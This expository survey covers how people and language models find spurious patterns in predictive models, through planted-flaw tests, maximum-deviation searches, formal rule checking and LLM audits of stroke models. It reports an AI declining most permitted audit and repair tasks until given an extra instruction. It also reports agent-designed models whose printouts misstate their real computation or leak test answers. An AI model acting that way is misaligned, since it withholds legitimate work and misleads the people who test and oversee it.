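If half of the components were spurious, 89% of the same inspector's flags would be right. Planting many flaws in one model therefore makes flags look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. When flaws are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than finding the last few flaws. With 5 spurious components in 100, raising the hit rate to 100% would make 34% of flags right, while halving the false-alarm rate would make 46% right.

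A 30% success rate may be acceptable if people investigate flags before deleting anything, as Caruana's team proposed for chronic lung disease. Checking 13 or 14 components is much less work than checking 100. But in a model with 4,000 components and the same rates, people would have to investigate 540 flags, and 40 spurious components would go unnoticed.

Both rates also depend on how readily an inspector flags components. Psychologists measure ability separately with d′, which converts each rate to a position on a bell curve and subtracts one from the other. Rates of 80% and 10% give a d′ of 2.12. Rates of 90% and 20% give the same d′, so the second inspector is no better at telling spurious components from sound ones, but flags components more readily. Only 19% of that inspector's flags would be right in the 100-component model, but the inspector would miss fewer faults. A hospital might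 prefer the second inspector if a missed fault could kill someone.

Tests with few flaws give imprecise results. An inspector who finds 4 of 5 flaws could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 28% to 99% (95% confidence interval). Planting a few flaws in each of many models gives researchers more data without making flaws unrealistically common.

The same method allows a fair comparison between readable models and post hoc explanations. Researchers could corrupt a dataset, train a GAM and a neural network on it, and confirm that both had learned the flaw. They could then give similar inspectors equal time with either the GAM's curves or the network's explanations. This would test the claim that readable models make faults easier to find, without requiring agreement on what "interpretable" means.

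### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

How often people find planted flaws is weak evidence of how often they would find natural ones if the planted flaws are easier to spot. Redrawing one curve in a GAM puts the whole flaw in one place, whereas a natural flaw may be spread over several correlated features. Corrupting the training data is more realistic, because the model then learns the flaw as it learns everything else, but researchers still have to think of the flaw first. Kaur's team reduced this problem by interviewing data scientists about flaws they had seen at work.

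Planted flaws can also share a telltale sign, like the middle word in Chen's excerpts. If every planted flaw is a sharp spike, an inspector can succeed by flagging spikes. Researchers could check for this by measuring how well a simple program finds the flaws by flagging the most jagged curves. They could also hide the feature names from some inspectors. A doctor who does equally well without knowing which curve is for asthma is not using medical knowledge to find the flaws.

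People who know that a test contains planted flaws may be more suspicious than they would be at work. Warnings made some of Adebayo's participants rate even a normal model lower. Including models with no planted flaws would show how often people flag a model out of suspicion alone.

False alarms are difficult to count in real models, because a component that nobody tampered with may still be spurious. This problem arose with the crowd noise in the applause recordings of Bolaños and colleagues. Researchers can avoid it by using artificial data, where they know every true relationship, but inspectors then cannot use their knowledge of the world.

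Testing inspectors on natural flaws that people have already discovered, such as the asthma effect, is also biased. Those flaws are probably easier to find than the ones that remain, since somebody noticed them, and experienced inspectors may have read about them. Planted flaws are therefore better for comparing inspectors, or kinds of model, than for estimating how many faults an inspection missed.

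Lee and colleagues recently argued that claims about how a model works should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An inspector could meet the last requirement by writing down, before anyone collects the data, which patients the model will misjudge at another hospital and in which direction. This would test inspectors on natural flaws that nobody has found yet. Someone who flagged the asthma curve would predict that the model underestimates deaths among asthma patients at hospitals that do not send them straight to intensive care. If deaths at one of these hospitals matched the model's estimates, the flag would have been a false alarm for that hospital.

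## Calculating where a model departs most from a trusted one

An inspector can easily miss one odd curve among thousands. A computer can search them all in moments, but spurious elements have no distinctive shape for it to look for. Wei and colleagues, a team at IBM that included Varshney, proposed searching instead for the inputs on which a new model disagrees most with one that people already trust. They wanted to quantify the claim that readable models are safer and to automate some of the inspection.

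### Defining the largest disagreement

Write f for the new model. The method also needs a reference model f₀, which people already regard as safe, and a certification set C, which holds every input that the check should cover. A deviation function D measures how far apart two outputs are. The maximum deviation is then

max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x))

Suppose both models output probabilities and D is the absolute difference between them. A maximum deviation of 0.05 means that the new model stays within five percentage points of the reference on every input in C. No test on a sample of cases could establish this. If the maximum deviation is large, people can examine the input that produced it. Wei's team considers that input as important as the number, and advises against simply choosing the model with the lowest maximum deviation.

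The simplest reference model always outputs the same value, such as the average prediction. Better references include credit scores and medical scorecards that professionals have used for decades, or a readable model that experts have checked. In semiconductor manufacturing, for instance, engineers let a decision tree predict measurements only if it relies on features that make sense for the process, such as pressure and temperature. A model with a long record of use can also be the reference, even if nobody can read it. American regulators allow the maker of a medical device to show that a revised version is substantially equivalent to the approved one, and Wei's team suggests using a small maximum deviation as evidence of equivalence.

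The certification set should include every input the model could receive, however unlikely. A body temperature of 27°C is extremely rare but possible, so it belongs in the set. If a hospital trained a model on men and now wants to use it for women, the set should include women. Ordinary testing gives such cases little or no weight.

When a model has many features, most combinations of their values are unrealistic. A developer can therefore limit the calculation to inputs within a distance r of at least one real example, measured feature by feature. With r = 0, this set contains only the examples, and as r grows, it expands to cover all possible inputs.

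The deviation function has to be zero when the outputs agree, and it must not shrink as they move apart. The choice of function affects which disagreements count as largest. If one model puts a patient's risk at 0.1% and the other at 1%, the absolute difference is 0.009, compared with 0.1 for risks of 50% and 60%. In log-odds, the first gap is larger, at 2.31 against 0.41. A hospital worried about a rare but fatal complication might therefore prefer to measure deviation in log-odds.

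### Searching trees and additive models

A model with 20 features that take ten values each has 10²⁰ possible inputs. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years to finish, but the structure of a readable model often makes it unnecessary to check them all.

A decision tree makes the same prediction for every input that reaches a given leaf, so a program can compare leaves instead of inputs. For each pair of leaves, one from f and one from f₀, it checks whether any input in C reaches both and, if so, calculates the deviation between the two predictions. Trees with 50 and 8 leaves require at most 400 of these calculations.

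In a GAM, each feature has its own term in the sum, so the program can find the highest possible sum by picking the highest value on each curve separately. It can find the lowest the same way.

Suppose a GAM has two features and a baseline of zero. Its first shape function takes the values −1, 0 and 2, and its second takes −1.5 and 0. The reference model always predicts 0.5.

| | First feature | Second feature | Sum | Probability | Distance from 0.5 |
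|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 |
| Lowest | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 0.076 | 0.424 |

The maximum deviation is 0.424. The program can ignore the other four combinations because their sums lie between these two, and the logistic function increases with the sum, so their probabilities also lie in between. With 20 features that each take ten values, the program needs to look up only 200 values on the curves.

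If the reference is a tree, the program repeats this search in each leaf, where the reference is constant, so an eight-leaf tree requires 16 sums. If the reference is another GAM, the program subtracts one model's curves from the other's and searches the differences. This works only on the scale where both models are additive, which is usually log-odds. The input with the largest gap in log-odds may not have the largest gap in probability.

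The shortcut fails when a GAM has terms for pairs of features. If one term depends on both age and heart rate, the age that gives the highest sum can vary with the heart rate, so the program cannot choose the two values separately. Wei and colleagues left such terms out of the EBMs they tested. The shortcut would not work on Caruana's most accurate pneumonia model, which had ten pairwise terms.

### Bounding a forest

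A program can also limit how far a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, departs from a reference tree.

Each leaf of each tree, including the leaves of the reference, is a dot in a graph, and a line connects two dots if some input reaches both leaves. Any input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, so it corresponds to a clique, a set of dots that are all connected to each other, with one dot per tree. The program looks for the clique with the largest deviation.

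There are usually too many cliques to check, so the program builds them one leaf at a time and abandons any that cannot exceed the largest deviation found so far. Suppose a forest has three trees and the reference predicts 0.2. The program has chosen a leaf in the first tree that predicts 0.9, and the highest predictions compatible with that leaf are 0.8 in the second tree and 0.7 in the third. The forest's average can then be at most 0.8, for a deviation of 0.6. The true limit may be lower, because there may be no single input that reaches both of those later leaves. If the program has already found an input with a deviation of 0.65, it can skip this branch.

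The program can stop at any time and report bounds on the maximum deviation. The best complete clique found so far gives the lower bound, and the most that any unexplored branch could reach gives the upper bound. Wei's team stopped each search after two hours. On one dataset, the upper bound fell as they added trees to the forest, perhaps because averaging more trees makes the predictions smoother. But cliques were also harder to complete in the larger forests, which left the true maximum less certain.

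A program can check some models that people cannot read. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes ensembles with a structure that lets a program work out, tree by tree, the most damaging small change to an input. These results support building models whose structure a program can exploit, a goal that overlaps with building models that people can read but is different from it.

### Models that a program can only query

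Sometimes a program has only query access, so it has to try inputs one by one. Wei's team used results on search algorithms to compare this case with one in which both models are readable. They measured regret, the gap between the true maximum deviation and the largest deviation the program has found after q queries.

In this approach, a model is interpretable if the certification set can easily be divided into a few pieces within which the model's output changes smoothly. For a decision tree, the pieces are the leaves. A linear model needs only one piece, however many features it has, so the definition reflects how easily a computer can analyze a model better than how easily a person can understand it.

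If both models are black boxes, the regret is at most a constant times

(ln q / q)^(1/(v + 2))

Here v describes how hard the maximum is to find, and it is high when a search has to cover many inputs with deviations close to the maximum. If both models are interpretable, the regret is at most a constant times

(π / q)^(β/(d + 2β))

In this formula, d is the number of features and π is the number of pieces left after overlaying the two models' divisions, which is at most the product of the number of pieces in each model. The number β describes smoothness and equals 1 when a change in the output is at most proportional to the change in the input. The second bound is better when v is much larger than d/β, which can happen when a black box's output changes abruptly.

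This supports readable models less than it may seem to. With β = 1, halving the second bound takes 16 times as many queries for two features and 2²², or about four million, times as many for 20. Both formulas are also upper limits, so they do not prove that a search of a particular black box will do worse. Wei's team also found no improvement over two black boxes when only one of the two models is interpretable. A hospital might well want to make that kind of comparison, between an opaque product and a scorecard it already trusts.

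The comparison also assumes that nobody can use the opaque model's internals. That may be true for a hospital that buys a product, but a developer has all the weights of its own network.

### Census incomes and mortgages

Wei and colleagues first tried the method on the Adult Income dataset, where the task is to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The reference was a tree with eight leaves and 85.0% accuracy, and the new model was an EBM with 86.2%. One leaf holds married, well-educated people with large capital gains and predicts a 99.6% chance that they have a high income. The program searched that leaf for the people for whom the EBM predicted the lowest chance.

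For large certification sets, the answer always included a capital loss between $1,598 and $1,759. The EBM's curve for capital losses drops to a strangely low value in that interval. People who report capital losses usually have high incomes, since they use the losses to offset gains on their tax returns, so the researchers suspected an artifact of the data. They recommended investigating it but did not report doing so.

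The result depended on the size of the certification set. With r at 0.6 or below, the program selected people with capital losses of at most $78, and the odd interval did not appear until r reached 0.8. A check limited to people very similar to those in the test data would have missed it.

The second dataset was a sample of American mortgage applications from 2018. The researchers imagined a lender that used an eight-leaf tree its experts considered sensible and was thinking of replacing it with an EBM. They searched in both directions.

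The EBM was most favourable compared with the tree for applicants whose debts were more than 52% of their income and who had requested preapproval. The tree gave these applicants a low chance of approval, but the EBM counted the preapproval request strongly in their favour. An expert might decide that the tree was right and that requesting preapproval should not make up for such a high risk.

Where the EBM was least favourable, the tree put the chance of approval at 65.2% for everyone in a leaf of less clear-cut cases. In the larger certification sets, the program picked out applicants in this leaf who had incomes of at most $28,500 and debts at 52% of income, and who wanted to borrow slightly more than the property was worth. An expert might well agree with the EBM this time, because the tree gives these applicants the same chance as much stronger ones. The lender could then improve the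 reference.

These two cases show why a large deviation does not prove that the new model is at fault. The calculation finds the disagreement, but people still have to decide which model is right. Wei's team did not test whether the calculation helps inspectors find more faults. Researchers could test this by planting flaws in a model and giving some inspectors only its curves and others the curves with a list of the largest deviations.

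The team also varied the complexity of the models. Allowing an EBM's curves to have more steps barely changed its maximum deviation, because finer steps did not make the curves reach higher or lower. For logistic regression, the deviation was sensitive to the total size of the weights. On the census data, trees and regressions stopped gaining accuracy beyond a certain complexity, while their maximum deviation kept rising. A developer could use this pattern to decide when a model is complex enough.

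### How the reference limits the search

The choice of reference largely determines which faults the program can find. In the surgical risk model from the beginning of this account, patients of 86 and over get −0.4 for age because of one hospital's unusual policy. Suppose we first compare this model with a constant reference of 15%. The model's highest risk is 33%, for patients aged 65 to 85 with a fast heart rate, and its lowest is 6%, for patients under 50 with a slower one, so the maximum deviation is 0.18. The program misses the fault because −0.4 is not the lowest value on the age curve, and neither extreme involves it.

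A second reference tree predicts a 10% risk for patients under 65 and 30% for everyone older. Among the older patients, the model's lowest value for age is −0.4. The program finds a patient aged 86 or over with a heart rate under 90, to whom the model gives a 7% risk. The deviation of 0.23 is the largest anywhere and shows where the fault is. The second reference works better than the first because it includes the medical knowledge that risk rises with age.

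A reference tree trained on the same hospital's records might have learned that patients over 85 are safe. The two models would then agree about those patients, and the comparison would not reveal the fault. The reference trees in both case studies were trained on the same data as the EBMs, so the program could not have found any spurious pattern that both had learned equally. This is a serious weakness, because different kinds of model can learn the same fault from the same data, as they did with asthma. A company could also deliberately choose a reference with the same faults as its product. Wei's team recommends documenting the choice openly to discourage this.

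Small effects are hard to find even with a good reference. In the pneumonia GAM that Wang's team edited, asthma lowered the log-odds by only 0.2. A search for the lowest predicted risk would select asthma along with the most favourable value of every other feature, but many of those values would probably contribute more. Wei's team printed the six largest contributions for each result, and an inspector who read only those might never see asthma.

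The input that produces the largest deviation may also be impossible. Some of the extreme cases in the census data included a female husband, which the researchers treated as contradictory, though this contributed little to the deviation. In a third dataset, on personal loans, the program found a logistic regression's largest deviation at an applicant with an annual income of $100 and debt payments of 999% of income. Formulas connect income, debt and instalments, so such an applicant may not be possible. If not, the calculated maximum is larger than any deviation that could occur in use.

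Impossible combinations are hard to exclude because the shortcut for GAMs depends on choosing each feature's value independently, which a rule forbidding certain pairs of values would prevent.

### Checking written rules instead

People who have no trusted model may still know a few things that a safe model must never do. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, checked models against written rules of this kind. The models predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways, using groundwater depth, distance to a free face such as a riverbank, slope, and the strength of the shaking. Their data came from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake.

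Kumar wrote four rules:

- **Groundwater:** the model must not predict sliding where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.
- **Shaking:** stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- **Distance:** the model must not predict sliding at sites more than 2.5 km from a free face where the shaking is weak.
- **Flat ground:** the same as the distance rule, but only for sites that are almost level.

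For each rule, a program called a solver then searched the whole range of inputs for a case that broke it. A solver either finds such a case or proves that none exists. Kumar also trained versions of the models with constraints that forced some or all of the curves to move in only one direction.

| Model | Accuracy | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 82.5% | All four |
| XGBoost, three features constrained | 69.3% | Groundwater, distance, flat ground |
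| EBM | 80.1% | All four |
| EBM, shaking constrained | 70.5% | Groundwater, distance, flat ground |
| EBM, all features constrained | 67.2% | Groundwater |

The unconstrained EBM predicted an 84% chance of sliding at a site a few metres from a free face, with groundwater at the 5-metre limit. Its groundwater curve lowered the risk at that depth, but the other features together outweighed it. An inspector who read the curves one at a time could find each reasonable and still miss the fault, which lies in their sum. This is a problem for the premise that a fault in a readable model will show up in a component.

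The EBM was also slower to check than the opaque model. The solver found violations of all four rules in the unconstrained XGBoost model within a second each, but needed 1,331 seconds to check the distance rule in the EBM. Most of the EBM's logical description came from six terms for pairs of features, the same kind of term that prevents Wei's shortcut from working.

A post hoc explanation would not have helped much. XGBoost gave a site with groundwater at 5.65 metres a 91% chance of sliding, and SHAP ranked groundwater last of the four features. An engineer reading the explanation would have seen three plausible reasons for the prediction and little to suggest that the prediction broke a rule.

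Obeying the rules greatly reduced measured accuracy, and none of the 33 versions that Kumar trained exceeded 80% while obeying all of them. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from spurious patterns. Forcing the EBM's shaking curve to rise lowered accuracy by almost ten points, which suggests that the reversed effect of shaking appears in much of the dataset, although Kumar describes it as confined to regions with little data. All the sites come from one earthquake, so the strength of the shaking may partly indicate where in the city a site lies. Data from another earthquake could show whether the unconstrained model's advantage is real.

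Written rules avoid the problem of a reference that shares the model's faults, provided that the rules come from outside the data, but somebody has to think of each one. Wei's program could find the interval without anyone suspecting capital losses, whereas a solver could have found it only if somebody had already written a rule about them. The thresholds in the rules can also be wrong. Kumar set them for Christchurch and recommends recalibrating them elsewhere.

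### Neural networks and simpler imitations

Wei and colleagues did not have an exact method for neural networks. They pointed out that existing verification tools handled one model at a time, which amounts to comparing it with a constant, and that researchers had mostly tested these tools on small neighbourhoods around known inputs. However, *NeuroDiff* (2020) had already compared two networks over a box of inputs, to check that a compressed network still behaves like the original.

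Such tools track the difference between the networks directly. Suppose one network multiplies its input by 1.0, the other multiplies it by 1.1, and the input lies between 0 and 10. Their outputs range from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 11. These ranges alone would allow a difference of up to 11. But the difference is always 0.1 times the input, so it cannot exceed 1. For real networks, the tools carry a bound like this through every layer.

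Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, note that deciding whether two networks always stay within a given distance of each other is coNP-complete. No known method can therefore guarantee a quick answer for every pair of networks. Earlier work on whether two classifiers always choose the same answer gave guarantees only for small parts of the input space.

Teuber's team therefore proposed requiring the new network to agree with the reference only where the reference is sufficiently confident. A program can often prove this weaker requirement over much larger regions. On networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, their tool was typically more than 300 times as fast as a leading verifier designed for single networks. But its advantage comes from comparing networks with similar weights, such as a network and its pruned copy, so it would not help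 a hospital compare a neural network with an unrelated scorecard.

Tools for checking single networks have also improved, and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that they can now handle models with millions of parameters.

Another idea is to compare the reference with a readable imitation of the network. Write f̂ for the imitation. If D obeys the triangle inequality, as the absolute difference does, then

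max D(f, f₀) ≤ max D(f, f̂) + max D(f̂, f₀)

where every maximum is over the same certification set. The last term is easy to calculate if the imitation and the reference are both small trees. The middle term is the largest error that the imitation makes anywhere in the set, and Wei and colleagues knew of no post hoc method that guarantees a limit on it. Finding that limit could be as hard as the original problem.

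Suppose the imitation never differs from the reference by more than 0.08 and closely matches the network on 99% of test cases. On some untested input, it could still differ from the network by as much as 1. The bound on the difference between the network and the reference is then 1.08, which is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. This makes Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations precise. A good average match between the imitation and the network doesn't limit how far they can differ in the worst case, which is the case the safety check is meant to cover.

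Wei's team suggested training imitations to avoid large errors instead of reducing the average error, but did not know whether this would give even an approximate guarantee. Two of its members later worked on a narrower version of the problem in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024). Their method takes an explanation of one prediction and searches for the largest box around that input in which the explanation remains accurate enough. It needs only query access, but it covers one region at a time and its guarantee holds only with high probability, so it does not supply the missing term.

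### How common the disagreement is

A maximum deviation does not measure how many people a disagreement affects. Wei and colleagues left probabilities out on purpose, because harmful outputs often come from inputs that nobody expected. They acknowledge that the result can be too cautious. A developer choosing between fixing an error that affects one patient in a million and one that affects one in fifty also needs to know the frequencies.

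*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) describes a way to find regions of inputs where two models disagree. A program runs both models on a sample of inputs, labels each input by whether the models agree, and trains a small decision tree to predict the label. The branches that end in disagreement become rules, so an inspector might learn that two loan models differ for applicants with high debts and a preapproval request. Because the rules come from a sample, they can miss a rare case that an exact search would find. *VERBA* (2025) uses a language model to describe the differences between two models in prose.

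Other researchers have worked on updates, where the reference is the version already in use. In *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), developers declare before training which inputs an update is supposed to affect, then measure how often decisions change outside that group. A bank might declare that an update should affect only self-employed applicants, then find that it also changed decisions for 3% of other applicants. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) limits how much the average score may fall in each of several groups chosen in advance. A fault that affects only a few members of a group could pass either test, but a search for the maximum deviation would not discount it for being rare.

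Average measures can, however, help determine whether a deviation is harmful. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses the fact that when two models give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong. If they disagree on 1% of cases, their error rates can differ by at most one percentage point, and people need the correct answers only for that 1% to find out which model is better.

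## Whether a language model can do the inspection

A search for the maximum deviation finds a disagreement, but somebody still has to judge it. Doctors could do this for a few dozen curves, but they could hardly do it for the 4,000 terms in Caruana's model of hospital readmissions. A language model trained on medical text might supply some of a doctor's knowledge and could work through every term. Researchers first tried this on readable models, whose curves are easy to write out as text. By late 2026, a newer language model was finding planted flaws in opaque models that it could only query, which raises the question of whether the models need to be readable at all.

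### Curves written out as text

Lengerich, Bordt, Caruana and colleagues (2023) presented a program called TalkToEBM in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*. An EBM's shape functions are step functions, so the program can write each one out exactly as a list of intervals and values. In a model of the pneumonia data, for example, ages from 18 to 50.5 contribute −0.467 to the log-odds and ages from 88.5 to 106 contribute +0.503. The program sends a language model one list at a time and prompts it to describe the curve and point out anything surprising. It then sends the language model all of these descriptions together and prompts it to describe the whole EBM.

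This only works because a GAM can be split into separate curves. The whole pneumonia model took 43,592 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), more than the limit of about 32,000 for the version of GPT-4 available in 2023. The longest single curve took 2,345 tokens.

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, measured how accurately two OpenAI models read 31 such curves:

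| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the value at a given point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump in a curve | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

A few lines of code would get all of these right, but a language model might also be able to judge whether a curve makes medical sense. GPT-4 pointed out that the predicted risk of death fell once creatinine rose above about 5, although high creatinine usually means that the kidneys are failing. It suggested that there might be too few such patients for a reliable estimate, or that they had received more aggressive care, which explains the asthma effect. A clinician rated this answer accurate and potentially useful.

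With the same approach, GPT-4 produced a ranked list of surprises for the whole pneumonia model, covering six features: heart rate, systolic blood pressure, albumin, immature white blood cells, creatinine and sodium. The list omitted asthma, although the asthma effect is the best-known fault in models of this dataset. The blood pressure entry looks like a false alarm. GPT-4 flagged the fall in risk as blood pressure rose, but doctors expect pneumonia patients with very low blood pressure to die more often. Neither paper planted flaws or counted false alarms, so their results are not enough to calculate how accurately GPT-4 finds flaws.

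A language model may also repeat what it learned from published papers instead of reading the curve. When Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 what was surprising in a pneumonia model but gave it no model, it listed five surprises, including a lower death rate among smokers. GPT-4 replied that it had no graphs to look at.

Bordt and colleagues altered the curves to test whether GPT-4 was making things up. In a model of who survived the Titanic, they swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 reported that being male raised the chance of survival and called this counterintuitive. They also turned every curve upside down in a model that recognises *Iris setosa*, a flower with short, narrow petals. GPT-4 now described a flower with long, wide petals, so it was reading the altered model. An inspector should object to that description, but in the printed passage GPT-4 went no further than recommending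 validation by experts.

A language model's description can also depend on how the curve is presented. Lengerich's team found that GPT-4 described a curve differently after they shifted it upwards to make every value positive, even though lowering the baseline by the same amount would keep every prediction the same.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, tested how well a language model can answer questions about a fitted model, such as what it predicts for a given input, using only the fitted model's printed text. The language model answered 49% of the questions correctly from an EBM's printout and did worst with long printouts. When a coding agent redesigned the fitted models to be easier to read, the score reached 78%. However, several of the redesigned models print a simplified equation but calculate their predictions with a more exact one. The printed equation is then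 a post hoc explanation, and it could omit a spurious element of the model. A few designs also included the answers to the test questions in their printouts.

### Auditing stroke models by queries alone

In 2023, Lengerich's team thought it unlikely that language models of the time could directly explain neural networks or large collections of trees. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave this task to GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model. Astra could write code that sent made-up patients to a model and received the predicted log-odds, but it had no access to curves or weights.

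The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Each patient has 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and whether an arm was weak. Liu and Yang trained a logistic regression, an EBM, a set of boosted trees and a neural network to predict death within six months, and another four to predict death or dependency. They trained on patients who joined the trial before April 1995 and tested on the later ones.

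From each of these eight clean models they made three flawed copies, one for each kind of flaw:

- **An underestimated group.** The copy lowers the log-odds by 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision. This turns a predicted risk of 20% into 8%.
- **A reversed risk factor.** Drowsiness, for example, lowers the predicted risk by as much as it used to raise it.
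- **An implausible step.** The log-odds jump by 1, up or down, above some cut-off, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions. The request was for problems of exactly these three kinds, in a form a program could check, but it did not mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before they trained any model. Before the first audit, they sealed the list of flaws and then amended seven points of the plan. A program did all the judging. For example, it counted a reported group as a find only if at least half of the patients in the reported and planted groups combined were in both.

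Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, typically in about 15 minutes. It listed the flaw first in 68 of those 69. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 24 independent results. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%.

| Kind of model | AUC for predicting death | Fit of Astra's formula (R²) | Audits that found the flaw | Problems reported per audit |
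|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.794 | 0.995 | 15 of 18 | 1.5 |
| EBM | 0.794 | 0.990 | 18 of 18 | 22.5 |
| Boosted trees | 0.792 | 0.977 | 18 of 18 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.789 | 0.941 | 18 of 18 | 4.1 |

The R² column shows the results of a second task, in which Astra had to write a formula that reproduced the model's log-odds. An R² of 1 would mean a perfect match on the test patients. Astra's formulas averaged 0.976, compared with 0.959 for formulas that an analyst fitted without a language model. But Astra's had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, so a doctor could test one but could hardly understand it.

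The flaw that Astra missed was in one of the most readable models, the logistic regression for death. Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are. Because a logistic regression is a weighted sum, this amounts to changing one weight from about +0.29 to −0.29. Anyone with the list of weights could have seen the wrong sign, as the researchers of the 1990s did with asthma. Seeing it might not have been enough for Astra, though. Its formulas for the logistic regressions were nearly exact, so it had probably measured the negative effect and not counted it as a problem.

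Liu and Yang also wrote a conventional program to search for the flaws using queries. It found all 24, and none of its 45 reports was wrong. This is a demanding comparison for Astra, because Liu and Yang had designed the flaws and gave the program a list of established risk factors for stroke patients, while Astra had to supply that medical knowledge and devise its own search. But the program's results show that these flaws were easy to find for anyone who knew what form they took.

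### A long list of small problems

The audits of all 32 models produced 1,132 reported problems, and the program could check 1,089 of them. To pass, a reported step or group had to correspond to a shift of at least 0.25 in the model's average log-odds, and a reported reversal had to point the wrong way on average. 60% failed, though Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail.

They then sorted the 655 failures, using thresholds they chose after seeing the results. In 412 cases, the effect existed but was smaller than 0.25. Another 79 reports were true of at least 5% of patients, but not on average. The remaining 164, or 15% of everything checked, described effects that could not be found in the model. Most of the failures therefore accurately described effects too small to matter. EBMs and boosted trees attracted the most reports because their predictions change in steps. A doctor looking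 at an EBM's curve would see the same steps, but as small variations in a line with a clear overall shape.

Astra did badly at clearing models, reporting at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. The first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of these audits, and in 11 it could not be found in the model. A hospital that rejected every model with a reported problem would have caught nearly all the flawed models, but it would also have rejected a clean model in 88% of the clean-model audits. Some of those rejections might have been justified, since "clean" means only that nobody had planted a problem.

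These reports are at least easy to check. Astra produced them by querying the model, so a program can test them by querying it again, without data on patient outcomes. Liu and Yang's check would have shortened the list from 1,089 to 434 before anyone had to read it.

### Which oddities hold in later patients

Astra also listed relationships in the clean models that a doctor would not expect, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. After merging duplicates, Liu and Yang had 601 relationships that were not already established. They tested each one on the patients who joined the trial later, adjusting for the other inputs.

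Only 68 of Astra's 601 relationships held, or 11%. Random pairs of inputs with a randomly chosen direction held 6% of the time. An ordinary statistical scan of the training data produced a shorter list of its strongest candidates, and 28% of those held. When Liu and Yang first discarded everything that failed the same test on the training data, the rates were similar, at 33% for Astra and 30% for the scan. Counted once per outcome, 19 of Astra's relationships passed both tests, and the scan had also found 16 of them.

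Most of the unexpected patterns in these models were probably noise, and an accurate reader of a model will report its noise too. This would help an inspector who mistook an odd curve for a discovery, but it does not help much in finding spurious patterns such as the asthma effect, which usually hold in new patients from the same hospitals. All 68 relationships also kept their direction when Liu and Yang left out any one of the trial's 36 countries, but most of the data stayed the same each time.

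### Reading weights against asking questions

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested whether giving a language model a network's weights, which determine every prediction, reveals more than letting it query the network. They trained the networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Because the patients were simulated, Liu and Yang knew every true relationship in the data. In some networks they planted an extra relationship, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high. They gave the laboratory values neutral names so that medical knowledge could not help the language model.

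Astra received the networks as weights in text with no tools, as a calculator loaded with the weights, or as a calculator that returned only predictions. Without tools, it found the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights, but in only 4 of 6 on networks with 3,457. With either calculator, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted. Twelve of the 39 attempts used the predictions-only calculator and were just as accurate as the rest.

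One of the failed attempts shows why the weights added so little. Astra could not do the arithmetic for many patients, so it worked out how the prediction changes around one typical patient and assumed it changes the same way for all patients. The calculation was correct but described only a small part of the network. To learn what the weights do for other patients, one has to compute the network's output for them, and a query returns that output anyway.

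The same study includes a fault that entered through the training data, as natural spurious elements do. In Liu and Yang's scenario, families took dying patients home, so the records missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. A network trained on these records underestimated that group's log-odds by 1.6. Astra, using a calculator, identified the group almost exactly in all six audits, three with the weights and three without. It raised a false alarm in one of six audits of a network trained on correct records. Two other OpenAI models found the group but placed the age limit at 70, and a third missed the group. A program that tried every combination of up to three conditions also placed the limit at 70, in less than a second.

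A person reading a GAM would have had trouble spotting this fault. An additive model has no term for women farmers over 65, so the missing deaths would have made its curves for sex, occupation and age each slightly too low.

Unlike detection, repair cannot be done through queries. When Astra edited the weights with the help of a calculator, it raised the group's log-odds by almost 1.5, close to the 1.6 Liu and Yang had asked for, but it also changed everybody else's by 0.2 on average. A short script did slightly better. In a decision tree with a leaf for that group, the same repair would have meant changing one number.

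Whether Astra attempted a task depended on its instructions. It declined 17 of 21 audits and repairs when it had no tools and was told only to answer the user's request. It wrote, for example, that a group's risk can't be judged too low without stating what it should be compared with. Liu and Yang then added a paragraph telling it to choose a reasonable comparison and continue, and it declined none of 24. Someone testing a language model as an inspector could easily mistake the earlier refusals for a lack of ability.

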